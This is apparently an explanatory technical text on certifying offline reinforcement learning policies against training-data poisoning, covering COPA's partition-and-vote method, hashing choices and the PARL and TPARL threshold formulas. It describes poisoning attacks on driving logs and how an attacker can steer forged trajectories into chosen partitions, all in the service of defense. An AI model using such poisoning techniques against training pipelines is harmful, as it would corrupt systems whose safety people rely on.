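# Certified Robustness of Offline-Trained Policies by Dataset Partitioning and Voting

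## Offline training, poisoned trajectories and what a certificate promises

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a stored log of past behavior. Anyone who can write to that log can influence the policy, and a certificate of robustness proves that this influence stays within a stated limit. One way to obtain such a proof is to split the log into disjoint parts, train a separate policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action. A tampered episode then affects only one or two of the votes. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first certificates of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, adapting a method that *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced for classifiers.

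### Learning from a fixed log

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. At time step $t$, an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, and moves to a new state. The environment draws the new state from a probability distribution $P(s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state might be the camera images and speedometer reading, the actions might be to brake, hold speed or accelerate, and the reward might be a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a collision.

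A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode of $H$ steps, averaged over whatever chance there is in the starting state and in the environment:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad a_t = \pi(s_t).$$

Wu and colleagues call this quantity the cumulative reward. Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less, and the definition can easily include this factor. A transition is one step of an episode, consisting of state, action, reward and next state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of transitions from one episode.

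In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, an agent learns a good policy by trial and error, acting in an environment and adjusting to the results. In the offline version, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm learns from a static dataset that another, possibly unknown, policy collected, and it doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. (This is Sergey Levine; Alexander Levine co-wrote *Deep Partition Aggregation*.) They give the example of medicine, where letting a partly trained policy experiment on patients would be dangerous, but hospitals have records of treatments that physicians chose. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also cites the cost of collecting data and the danger of training in live settings, including autonomous driving.

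The drawback of offline training is that the learner cannot test its beliefs. An online agent with a false idea about what braking does can brake and find out. An offline learner has only the log, so if the log is wrong, the first correction comes after deployment. Some theory supports this worry. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues that offline learning is strictly harder than online learning to protect against corrupted data in linear Markov decision processes, a restricted class of problems.

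### A driving log with outside contributors

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model does later. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) say that offline reinforcement learning is exposed to poisoning because it relies on datasets from outside sources. One example of such a source is the users of openpilot, driver-assistance software developed by the company comma. The company describes a neural network that learned to drive from millions of miles of recorded driving. In the software's README, it tells users that openpilot uploads their driving data by default and that the company uses the data to train better models. This gives people outside the company a way to put episodes into a training set.

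Suppose a firm trains an offline policy on 1,000 driving trajectories, ten of which come from a hostile contributor. In each of the ten, a car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian steps out, the car accelerates, and the log records a high reward. The contributor can invent all of this, because they write the states, actions and rewards themselves. A policy trained on the whole log may learn to accelerate at such crossings and drive normally everywhere else, and routine test drives would then not reveal the problem. Researchers are still studying attacks of this kind. *UBA-ORL* (2026), for example, replaces batches of episodes to represent batches sent in by separate contributors.

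The threat model, the statement of what an attacker may change and how much of it, is generous to the attacker in *COPA*. Write $D$ for the clean dataset and $\tilde{D}$ for the one that reaches the training algorithm. The attacker may insert trajectories, delete them, or replace them with others of arbitrary content. The only limit is on how many, and the measure is the symmetric difference between the two datasets, which contains every trajectory that is in one of them and not in the other:

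$$D \ominus \tilde{D} = (D \setminus \tilde{D}) \cup (\tilde{D} \setminus D).$$

The poisoning size, $K$, is the number of trajectories in this set. Replacing ten trajectories gives a poisoning size of 20, because the ten originals are only in $D$ and the ten forgeries are only in $\tilde{D}$. The log still holds 1,000 trajectories, so the change can't be detected from its length.

| Change to a log of 1,000 trajectories | Only in $D$ | Only in $\tilde{D}$ | Poisoning size $K$ |
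|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Replace 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Replace 10 and insert 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Counting a replacement twice matches what can happen in the vote. The original trajectory leaves one part of the split log and the forged one may land in another, so two voters can change. Liu and colleagues instead count an alteration as a single change, so ten replaced trajectories have size 10 in their notation. A reader has to convert between the two counts before comparing their figures with those of *COPA*.

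The unit is also coarse, because changing one reward in one transition produces a different trajectory and counts as 2 toward the attacker's total, the same as forging the whole episode. The guarantees therefore place no limit on how extreme a forged episode can be. They do assume that the attacker leaves the training algorithm alone and that the environment is clean when the policy runs.

### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

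Most defenses against poisoning are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against a number of attacks and report that they reduce the damage. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) is a recent example for offline learning. It trains a discriminator (a model that distinguishes two kinds of data) against a small reference set of vetted trajectories, then uses it to give suspicious trajectories less weight in training. *dataRLsec* (2026) credits this method with strong resistance to several kinds of poisoning, but notes that a clean reference set may not exist in a given domain and that the method could struggle with very finely modeled attacks.

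That last weakness is hard for any empirical defense to avoid. An attacker who knows how the discriminator works can design trajectories to get past it, and earlier experiments are no evidence about an attack that nobody had thought of yet. More testing helps only to a point, because poisoned trajectories can contain anything and there are far too many possible datasets within a poisoning size of 20 to test them all.

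Levine and Feizi define a certificate for an input as a lower bound on the amount of tampering with the training set that could change the output for that input. No attack below the bound can change the output, whatever the attacker knows about the defense and however much computing power is available, so the guarantee is not limited to a list of particular attacks. The proof depends on how training is organized. With a partitioned dataset, it works mainly because each inserted or removed trajectory affects only one part.

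Certificates in this sense also differ from older theoretical guarantees. Wu and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, note that earlier robustness bounds for reinforcement learning either assume a simplified environment or measure the distance to the best possible policy, which nobody has in practice. A certificate, by contrast, is a number the developer can compute from the trained policies.

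### Action stability and the return bound

*COPA* offers two guarantees. In both, $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a deployed policy, $\pi = \mathcal{M}(D)$ is the policy from clean data, and $\tilde{\pi} = \mathcal{M}(\tilde{D})$ is the policy from poisoned data.

Action stability concerns one state $s$. It holds up to a tolerable poisoning threshold $\overline{K}$ if

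$$\tilde{\pi}(s) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{D} \text{ with } |D \ominus \tilde{D}| \le \overline{K}.$$

In words, no attack of size $\overline{K}$ or less can change the policy's action at $s$. Some of the voting rules in *COPA* look at several recent states, in which case $s$ stands for that short sequence. Each state has its own threshold. If the threshold at the crossing with the pedestrian is 20, the ten forged replacements cannot stop the car from braking there, provided the clean policy brakes. If the threshold is 19, the guarantee covers only nine replacements.

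The return bound concerns a whole episode. It is a number $\underline{J}_K$ such that

$$\underline{J}_K \le J(\tilde{\pi}) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{D} \text{ with } |D \ominus \tilde{D}| \le K.$$

If a policy earns 30 on clean data and $\underline{J}_{20} = 22$, then no attack of size 20 or less can push its return below 22. Such an attack may still change the policy's actions and route, because the certificate bounds only the total return.

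A classifier doesn't need the second guarantee, because its answer for one image doesn't affect which image comes next. An attack that changes one prediction therefore changes the overall score by only one case. A policy's action, however, helps determine the next state. In a deterministic environment that always starts in the same state, if every action on the clean run has a threshold of at least $K$, the poisoned policy takes the same actions, visits the same states and earns the same return. But if even one action's threshold is below $K$, the attacker may be able to change that action and send the episode into states that the clean run never visited. The thresholds along the clean run give no information about those states. A run in which 99% of actions are stable can therefore lose almost all of its return, or none of it if the changed action is harmless.

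Errors can compound in this way without any attacker. Levine and colleagues give the example of a policy that imitates perfect action labels and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, compared with $H\epsilon$ for a learner that can collect fresh labels in the states it visits. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, and ignoring a constant term, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes. They differ because one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar states, where the error rate no longer holds and the policy may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. A poisoner can also target the step at which a mistake does the most damage.

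Action stability is still worth certifying when the return has a guaranteed lower bound. If the clean return is 30 and the bound is 22, the policy can lose up to 8 anywhere in the episode, and if the reward function penalizes hitting a pedestrian too lightly, a collision may fall within that loss. Wu and colleagues give braking for pedestrians as an example of an action that deserves its own guarantee.

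### When the log in hand may already be poisoned

Both definitions concern changes an attacker could make to a clean dataset $D$. A developer often has only a log that may already contain forgeries, with no clean copy to compare it with, so it may be unclear what a certificate computed from that log guarantees.

A developer can certify action stability using the observed log, even if it is poisoned. Levine and Feizi's theorem applies to any two training sets: if the second lies within the threshold computed from the first, both produce the same output. The proof does not require the first set to be the clean one, and the symmetric difference between the two sets has the same size in either order. Therefore, if the observed dataset lies within the threshold computed from it at a given state, measured from the clean dataset, the action at that state is the one the clean data would have produced.

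If the developer in the earlier example is confident that attackers replaced at most ten of the log's 1,000 trajectories, the log contains at most 20 changes, because each replacement removes one trajectory and adds another. If the threshold computed from the observed log is 24 at the pedestrian crossing, a policy trained on the original log would also brake there. A threshold of 12 at a motorway exit is too low to guarantee this, so the attack may or may not have changed the action there.

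The guarantee holds only if the poisoning stays within the assumed budget. The certificate neither detects poison nor estimates how much there is, so the budget has to be based on how the log was produced. For example, if outsiders can add episodes but cannot delete or edit anyone else's, the number of episodes they sent is a safe upper limit on the poisoning size.

The return bound is less useful when the observed log may already be poisoned. Computed from that log, it is a lower bound on the returns of policies trained on nearby logs, including the clean one. But the developer is deploying the policy trained on the observed log, and can learn that policy's return only by running it. The bound is more useful when a developer has audited a log, trusts it, and wants to know how far later tampering could lower the return after retraining.

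### Stable and wrong

Action stability measures whether a policy would act the same way if it had been trained on a different log, not whether it drives well. If most of the honest drivers in the log roll through stop signs, policies trained on separate parts of it will probably agree on rolling through, and the more firmly they agree, the higher the threshold will be. In an extreme case, a training procedure could ignore its data and always output "accelerate". No amount of poisoning could change the resulting policy's actions, but the policy would be unsafe.

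Levine and Feizi account for correctness in classification by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels are guaranteed not to change under an attack of a given size. They can do this because the test set includes the correct labels. A driving episode has no such labels, and when Wu and colleagues report the share of time steps whose threshold reaches a given size, they do not measure whether the actions are correct.

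Gaps in the log make things worse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the policy that collected the data never visits a state the best policy would visit, the dataset has no information about what to do there, and no algorithm can reliably improve on the collecting policy in that region. Policies may still agree at such a state, perhaps because they extrapolate in the same way, and a certificate will count that agreement as stability. The return bound gives more protection against this mistake. It covers every dataset within the poisoning size, including the clean one, so it can never exceed the clean policy's return, and a policy that drives badly cannot have a high bound.

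## Splitting the dataset when the data are trajectories

Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation for classifiers, which learn from separate labeled examples. Their method divides the training set $T$ into $u$ partitions (they write $k$) using a hash function $h$, a fixed rule that turns any example into a whole number. An example goes into the partition whose number is the remainder when $u$ divides its hash:

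$$T_i = \{t \in T : h(t) \equiv i \pmod u\}.$$

For images, the hash that assigns each image to a partition is the sum of its pixel values. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixels add up to 31,407 goes into partition 7, because 31,407 divided by 50 leaves a remainder of 7. This assignment doesn't depend on what else the training set contains. The method trains one classifier on each partition and outputs the class with the most votes.

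The guarantee holds because inserting or deleting an example changes only one partition, so $K$ such changes can alter at most $K$ classifiers and $K$ votes. Older ensemble methods lack this property because they draw each classifier's training set independently, so the same example can end up in many of them. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each classifier half of the data, which is good for accuracy but would let a single poisoned example reach about half of the ensemble.

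The test datasets included MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes). The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed label.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
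|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of voters, so adding partitions raises the largest possible certificate, but it also leaves each classifier with less data. On MNIST this is worthwhile, because classifiers trained on 20 images each are right only half the time, yet their combined vote is correct on 93% of digits. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

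### Transitions or whole trajectories

Before partitioning a log of trajectories, a developer has to decide what counts as one item. One option is a single transition. DQN, one of the algorithms Wu and colleagues use, estimates the future return of each action and can learn from isolated transitions, so training would still work if the steps of one episode went to different partitions.

Assigning transitions to partitions individually would break the guarantee. Suppose there are 50 partitions and an attacker inserts one trajectory of 1,000 steps. If the hash spreads transitions evenly, the chance that a given partition receives none of them is $(49/50)^{1000}$, or about 2 in a billion. The trajectory reaches practically every partition, so all 50 votes may change, and no action has a guarantee even at a poisoning size of 1. Shorter episodes cause the same problem. The simulated driving episodes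 in *COPA* last 30 steps, so one would reach about 23 of the 50 partitions on average, or 30 if the attacker designed each step to land in a new one, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

*COPA* therefore hashes whole trajectories, so every step of an episode goes to the same partition and an inserted episode affects only one subpolicy, whatever its length. The next table shows the largest number of partitions that each change could affect under the two choices, with 50 partitions and episodes of 1,000 steps.

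| Change to the log | Hashing transitions | Hashing trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one trajectory | 50 | 1 |
| Rewrite one trajectory completely | 50 | 2 |
| Edit one step of one trajectory | 2 | 2 |
| Edit one step in each of 13 trajectories | 26 | 26 |
| Rewrite 13 trajectories completely | 50 | 26 |

The last two rows show the effect of counting a one-step edit the same as a complete forgery. With 50 voters, no threshold can exceed 25, so even the 13 one-step edits, which have a poisoning size of 26, are outside every guarantee. In a log of 1,000 such episodes, the 13 edited steps are 0.0013% of the transitions and might do no harm, but the certificate does not depend on how many steps are edited within an episode.

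Hashing transitions would not help with those 13 edits, because each edited step can leave one partition and enter another. It could still help against an attacker who can alter only a limited number of steps, because a million transitions can fill many more partitions than 1,000 trajectories. More partitions mean more voters, which allow larger certificates, provided each voter still has enough data to learn from.

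The type of attacker to expect depends partly on when the data are altered. Liu and colleagues distinguish trajectory-level poisoning, which happens during data collection, from transition-level poisoning, which happens afterward. During collection, altering one step can affect the rest of the episode, so they measure the attack by the number of trajectories altered. Editing the data after collection changes only the edited steps, so they measure that attack by the number of transitions altered.

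The argument also extends to units larger than a trajectory. If a firm assigned driving data to partitions by contributor account, ten forged episodes from one account would all land in one partition, and the certified bound would be on the number of hostile accounts. This would require account records that attackers cannot fake and a limit on how many accounts they can open.

### What may decide the partition

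A trajectory's partition must depend on that trajectory alone. Suppose a firm numbers its trajectories in order of arrival and assigns them to the 50 partitions in turn. An attacker who inserts a trajectory at the beginning moves every later one into the next partition, and all 50 subpolicies change.

Sorting the log by content before assigning its entries to partitions in turn has the same flaw, although it makes the partitions more equal in size. Levine and Feizi use sorting in a variant of their method for attackers who can change only labels, where the images, and therefore their order, stay fixed. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, individual classifiers in this variant averaged 80.77% accuracy with sorting and 78.64% with hashing. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to the uneven partitions that hashing produces, since a classifier with too few examples loses more accuracy than one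 with extra examples gains.

The unevenness matters most for small datasets. The dataset that Wu and colleagues use for the Atari game Freeway has 121,892 trajectories. An even hash would put about 2,440 of them in each of 50 partitions, typically give or take 50 or so. With only 1,000 trajectories, each partition would get 20 on average, with a typical deviation of more than 4, so some subpolicies would learn from far fewer trajectories than others.

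*COPA* uses two hashes. For Atari games, where the state is an image of the screen, it adds up the pixel values in every frame of the trajectory and takes the remainder on division by $u$. For the driving simulator, the states are decimal numbers giving vehicle positions and velocities, so Wu and colleagues first turn each one into an integer. They take the number's 32-bit IEEE 754 representation, read each 16-bit half as a whole number, and add the two. The value 1.0 becomes 16,256 + 0 = 16,256, and 0.1 becomes 15,820 + 52,429 = 68,249. A trajectory containing only these two values would have a hash of 16,256 + 68,249 = 84,505 and, with 50 partitions, would go into partition 5.

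Both hashes use only the recorded states. An attacker who changes rewards or actions but not states cannot move a trajectory to another partition, so each altered trajectory affects one subpolicy instead of two. Levine and Feizi make the same observation about flipped labels. A threshold of 20 in *COPA* therefore covers 20 trajectories with falsified rewards, whereas the general count, which treats each replacement as two changes, would cover only ten.

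### Choosing where a forged trajectory lands

These hashes are easy to manipulate. Making one pixel brighter by a single unit moves a trajectory to the next partition, so an attacker who knows the rule can put a forged trajectory in any partition. The proof already allows for this by assuming that $K$ changed trajectories reach $K$ different partitions, the ones whose votes the attacker most wants to change. Wu and colleagues construct such an attack to prove that one of their certificates is tight, choosing part of each forged trajectory so that it hashes to the intended partition.

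Controlling placement does help an attacker. Twenty forged trajectories scattered at random over 50 partitions reach about 17 of them, because some land in the same partition. Those extra trajectories add no further damage, since each subpolicy has only one vote. Careful placement raises the number of partitions reached to 20, the number the certificate assumes. A developer could make placement harder by keeping the hash rule secret. That might reduce the damage from a real attack, but it would not change the certified threshold.

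### Training must be repeatable

The proof also requires that the same partition produce the same policy every time. Otherwise, a subpolicy whose data the attacker did not change could still vote differently after retraining, and the number of changed partitions would no longer limit the number of changed votes.

Neural networks do not meet this condition automatically, because training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each partition, so that their order in the file has no effect, and fix the random seed before training, using the partition's number as the seed. Giving every partition the same seed is equally valid, but when they tried it, the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and the vote on MNIST with 1,200 partitions was slightly less accurate (95.33%, against 95.85% with different seeds).

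Offline reinforcement learning has the same sources of randomness. For the Atari games, Wu and colleagues train each subpolicy for 50 epochs, with a million randomly sampled pieces of training data per epoch. The certificate requires the sampling to be a fixed function of the partition, which in practice means a fixed seed and a fixed order for the stored data. The seed can be any value that does not depend on the rest of the log. Differences in hardware or software can also matter, since small rounding errors may build up over a long training run and change a close decision.

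### Shared components that void the certificate

Each subpolicy must also not depend on the data used to train the others. Several common machine learning shortcuts break this rule, and any of them can let one forged trajectory influence all 50 votes.

In *COPA*'s threat model, no part of the log is safe to share between subpolicies, because attackers can forge even the states. This rules out training one encoder, a network that turns raw images into a compact set of features, on the whole log for every subpolicy to use. An encoder is the most tempting component to share because learning such features from 2% of a log is hard. Levine and Feizi can share one in their variant for label attacks because the encoder learns only from images, which attackers in that variant cannot change. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of a single classifier was 75.83%, compared with 23.20%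 for the standard method. In *COPA*'s setting, an encoder trained on separate data that the developer trusts would leave the certificate intact.

Normalization is easier to overlook. Developers often rescale inputs by subtracting the mean of the data and dividing by the standard deviation. If they compute these constants over the whole log, a single extreme entry affects every subpolicy. In a log of a million transitions, one recorded speed of a billion km/h raises the mean by 1,000 km/h. Levine and Feizi found this mistake in the training code they adapted, which used constants from the entire training set even when a model was learning from a small subset. They recomputed the constants for each partition.

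The same problem arises when a developer chooses hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, by testing them on the whole log. A few forged trajectories could change the developer's choice and therefore the training of every subpolicy. Choosing one setting by the subpolicies' average score has the same problem, even if the scores come from a clean simulator, because the average depends on every partition. Wu and colleagues avoid this by taking their settings from existing configuration files and training each subpolicy for a fixed number of epochs. A developer could also tune each subpolicy separately, as long as the tuning uses only that subpolicy's partition and trusted outside resources.

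Federated learning usually shares too much between models to be used for partitioned training. Its participants keep their data private, train local models and periodically combine them into one global model, which each then continues to train. Levine and Feizi point out that this offers no guarantee comparable to theirs, since it is hard to say how a change in one model's weights will affect the combined model's output. In offline reinforcement learning, *FORLER* (2026) reports that performance drops markedly when devices with low-quality datasets join the training, because they degrade the global policy, which then degrades good local policies on other devices. Partitioned training combines only the subpolicies' final choices of action, so a bad subpolicy can affect the vote but not the other subpolicies.

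### What each subpolicy loses

Independence means every subpolicy has to learn the whole task from a small part of the log. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, gives some idea of how small that part can be. They recorded DQN agents learning to play Atari games, then trained new agents offline on random fractions of the recorded trajectories from five games. With 10% or more of the data, the offline agents performed about as well as a fully trained online agent on most of the games, but with 1% their performance collapsed.

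Each of 50 partitions holds 2% of the log, which lies between these results, but percentages are a poor guide when logs differ in size. Agarwal and colleagues collected five logs per game, so 2% of all five is as much data as 10% of one. They also used scores from the live game to decide when to stop training, so their results may be somewhat optimistic for a developer who has only a log.

The amount of data is only part of the problem, since the log may cover some situations very thinly. If $m$ trajectories in the log contain a particular situation, the expected number of partitions with no example of it is $u(1 - 1/u)^m$. For 50 partitions, this gives:

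| Trajectories that show the situation | Expected partitions with no example |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 200 | 1 |

If 20 of a firm's trajectories show a pedestrian stepping out at a crossing, a policy trained on the whole log can learn from all 20. After splitting, about 33 subpolicies, a majority, have no such case in their training data. They may still brake, but the vote now depends on how well they generalize from braking for other obstacles.

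Levine and Feizi saw a similar effect in a dataset of German traffic signs photographed in widely varying light. With 50 partitions, the vote was 89.20% accurate and the median certificate was 20. With 100 partitions, these fell to 55.90% and 4. Adjusting the contrast to reduce the differences in lighting helped much more with 100 partitions than with 50. Levine and Feizi think this is because smaller partitions are more likely to lack some lighting conditions for some signs.

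Gaps may do more harm in reinforcement learning, where decisions build on one another. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how well a log covers patterns of several consecutive decisions, and derives an upper bound on learning error that grows exponentially as this coverage gets worse. Its attack finds rare patterns and poisons them, and the abstract reports that altering 1% of the dataset degraded the agent. Splitting a log also removes rare patterns from most partitions, but it does so by chance and doesn't target the patterns whose loss would do the most harm. The paper did not test partitioned training, so it supports the concern but does not measure how much partitioning hurts performance.

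Splitting can also prevent a subpolicy from combining good parts of different episodes. Suppose one driver takes a fast route from the depot to a bridge and then gets stuck in traffic, while another reaches the bridge slowly but takes a fast route from there to the warehouse. An algorithm such as DQN can learn from the second trajectory that being at the bridge is valuable, and pass that value back along the first. The resulting policy takes both fast routes, although no driver in the log did.

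This works only if both trajectories are in the same partition, which has a probability of 1 in 50. With 20 examples of each half, about five or six partitions would contain at least one of each. Voting does not make up for the loss, because subpolicies trained only on the fast start have no evidence that it leads to a good outcome, and those trained only on the fast finish have no examples of the fast way to the bridge. This argument is based on how the algorithms work, not on an experiment. The effect should be small in a log with thousands of overlapping episodes per partition, and larger when good behavior is rare and scattered across a small log.

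The subpolicies may also differ in quality. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how training separately on many small datasets produces policies of differing and unknown quality, and value estimates of varying accuracy. Those datasets come from different sources, whereas a hash mixes all sources together, so the partitions should differ less. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that a few of their Freeway subpolicies failed to train at all.

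*COPA* gives every subpolicy an equal vote, including those that learned badly. If subpolicies with higher returns in their partitions got more votes, an attacker could forge trajectories with enormous rewards to make a poisoned subpolicy look like the best and give it the most influence. One trajectory could then shift the result by more than one ordinary vote.

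## Certifying the action chosen at a state

Every subpolicy has one equal vote, so a developer can work out the worst case by counting votes. An attack of poisoning size $K$ changes the training data of at most $K$ subpolicies, and in the worst case the attacker can make each of those vote for any action. The tolerable poisoning threshold at a state therefore depends on how many subpolicies would have to change their votes for a different action to win.

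Wu and colleagues propose three voting rules, and each needs its own calculation. PARL (Per-State Partition Aggregation) counts votes at the current state only. TPARL (Temporal Partition Aggregation) adds up votes over a fixed number of recent states. DPARL (Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation) also adds up votes over recent states, but sets the number of states at each step.

### PARL: half the vote margin

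Let $n_a(s)$ be the number of subpolicies that choose action $a$ at state $s$. PARL takes the action with the most votes:

$$\pi_P(s) = \arg\max_{a} n_a(s).$$

If two actions tie, PARL takes the one that comes earlier in a fixed order, such as numerical order.

Suppose that, of 50 subpolicies voting at a state, 30 vote to brake, 16 to hold speed and 4 to accelerate. An attacker who wants the car to hold its speed does best by corrupting subpolicies that vote to brake, because switching one of those votes to holding speed shrinks the margin of 14 by 2. Switching a vote to accelerate would shrink it by only 1. Seven corrupted subpolicies tie the vote at 23 each, and an eighth puts holding speed ahead by 24 to 22. If braking wins ties, its threshold is 7. If it loses them, seven corrupted subpolicies are enough to change the action, so the threshold is 6.

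The general formula, for a winning action $a$, is

$$\overline{K} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a(s) - \max_{a' \neq a}\big(n_{a'}(s) + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The outer brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbf{1}[a' < a]$ is 1 if the rival action $a'$ comes before $a$ in the order and 0 otherwise, so a rival that wins ties is counted as having one extra vote.

The derivation takes two lines. Corrupting $K$ subpolicies lowers the count for $a$ by at most $K$ and raises the count for $a'$ by at most $K$, so $a$ still beats $a'$ if

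$$n_a(s) - K \ge n_{a'}(s) + K + \mathbf{1}[a' < a].$$

Solving for $K$, taking the smallest bound over all rival actions, and rounding down gives the formula, which is Theorem 8 in *COPA*. Levine and Feizi had proved the same formula for classifiers, with an image in place of the state and classes in place of actions.

| Votes of 50 subpolicies | Margin | Threshold if the leading action wins ties | Threshold if it loses ties |
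|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0 | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| 45, 5, 0 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| 30, 16, 4 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| 30, 15, 5 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| 18, 16, 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The order of the actions affects the certificate only when the margin is even. Suppose 45 subpolicies vote to brake at a crossing and five vote to hold speed. If braking wins ties, the certificate covers ten replaced trajectories, which have a poisoning size of 20. If it doesn't, the certificate covers only nine. A developer can put braking first in the order, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the log.

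The calculation uses only the vote counts, not how the subpolicies learned, and a car could do it at every step while driving. Because it ignores training, the threshold has to assume a perfect attacker, who changes a subpolicy's vote with every forged trajectory. In practice a forged trajectory may fail to change the vote, especially if thousands of genuine trajectories in the same partition support the original action. A real attack may therefore need many more trajectories than the threshold.

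### Bottleneck states and temporal continuity

PARL's threshold is low wherever the subpolicies disagree, which is a serious problem in states where a wrong action has bad consequences. Wu and colleagues introduce the term "bottleneck states" for important states that are especially vulnerable to poisoning. Their example is from the video game Pong, where a bad move just before the ball reaches the paddle can lose the point. They suggest that such states lie close to the boundary between two decisions, either because the state is difficult or because poisoning has already affected some of the subpolicies.

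Disagreement and high stakes don't always go together, though, and vote counts measure only the disagreement. On an empty road, subpolicies may split evenly between two lanes because either would do, so the low threshold there is harmless. At a pedestrian crossing, the stakes are high, but the subpolicies may agree completely. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022), which studies attackers who tamper with a policy's observations while it runs, also uses Pong as an example, but only to show that stakes vary, since actions matter far more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is moving away.

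To raise the threshold at bottleneck states, Wu and colleagues also count the votes from the preceding states. This relies on temporal continuity, the assumption that good actions are usually similar from one step to the next. If nearly all the subpolicies chose "forward" at each of the last six steps and are evenly split now, their earlier agreement is some evidence that "forward" is still right.

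How well the assumption holds depends on the task. In the Atari game Freeway, the player crosses a road through traffic, and the right move is "forward" at most steps, with an occasional stop. In Breakout, another Atari game, the player must often change the paddle's direction to hit the ball. Highway, the driving simulator in *COPA*, also requires frequent changes of action. With 50 subpolicies trained by DQN, the PARL policy in Highway changed its action at about 56% of steps.

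Pooling votes therefore works best where it is needed less. Freeway is the environment where pooling usually raised the thresholds, and Wu and colleagues describe it as having very few bottleneck states. Breakout has clear bottleneck states, but there, as in Highway, PARL often did better than pooling. This makes sense because subpolicies can disagree when the situation is changing and only some of them have reacted, and the earlier votes then favor the old action. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues define bottleneck states more narrowly, as states where the subpolicies disagree but the best action is the same as before. Pooling suits such states, but there is no way to tell while the policy is running whether the best action has changed.

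### TPARL: votes over a fixed window

TPARL has a window size $W$, which the developer sets in advance. At step $t$ it adds up the votes for each action over the last $W$ states, or over all the states so far if there have been fewer than $W$. Let $w$ be the number of states it actually uses. The count for action $a$ is

$$N_a = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} n_a(s_{t-j}),$$

and TPARL takes the action with the highest count, breaking ties as PARL does. The subpolicies themselves still look at one state at a time.

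A corrupted subpolicy is more useful to the attacker under this rule because it has $w$ votes in the window instead of one. A single forged trajectory could change the subpolicy's vote at every state in the window, so the certificate must hold even if the attacker controls all $w$ votes.

Theorem 1 of *COPA* calculates how much damage each subpolicy could do. Take a rival action $a'$, and suppose that subpolicy $i$ casts $A_i$ of its votes in the window for the winning action $a$ and $B_i$ for the rival. It contributes $A_i - B_i$ to the margin between them. The worst it can do after corruption is to vote for $a'$ at every step, which contributes $-w$. The most by which it can shrink the margin is therefore

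$$h_i = A_i - B_i + w.$$

This is $2w$ for a subpolicy that always votes for $a$, and zero for one that always votes for $a'$ already. The total shrinkage that the winning action can survive is

$$\delta = N_a - N_{a'} - \mathbf{1}[a' < a].$$

The most efficient attack corrupts the subpolicies with the largest $h_i$. To find the threshold against this rival, sort these amounts from largest to smallest, add them up in that order, and count how many fit within $\delta$. Repeating this for every rival and taking the smallest result gives the threshold at step $t$:

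$$\overline{K}_t = \min_{a' \neq a}\; \max\left\{ p : \sum_{i=1}^{p} h^{(i)} \le \delta \right\},$$

where $h^{(1)}, h^{(2)}, \dots$ are the sorted amounts. The proof follows directly. An attack of size $\overline{K}_t$ or less corrupts at most $\overline{K}_t$ subpolicies, and they can't shrink the margin by more than the $\overline{K}_t$ largest amounts combined. Since those fit within $\delta$, the action $a$ keeps its lead. With a window of one state, the calculation gives the same threshold as PARL's formula.

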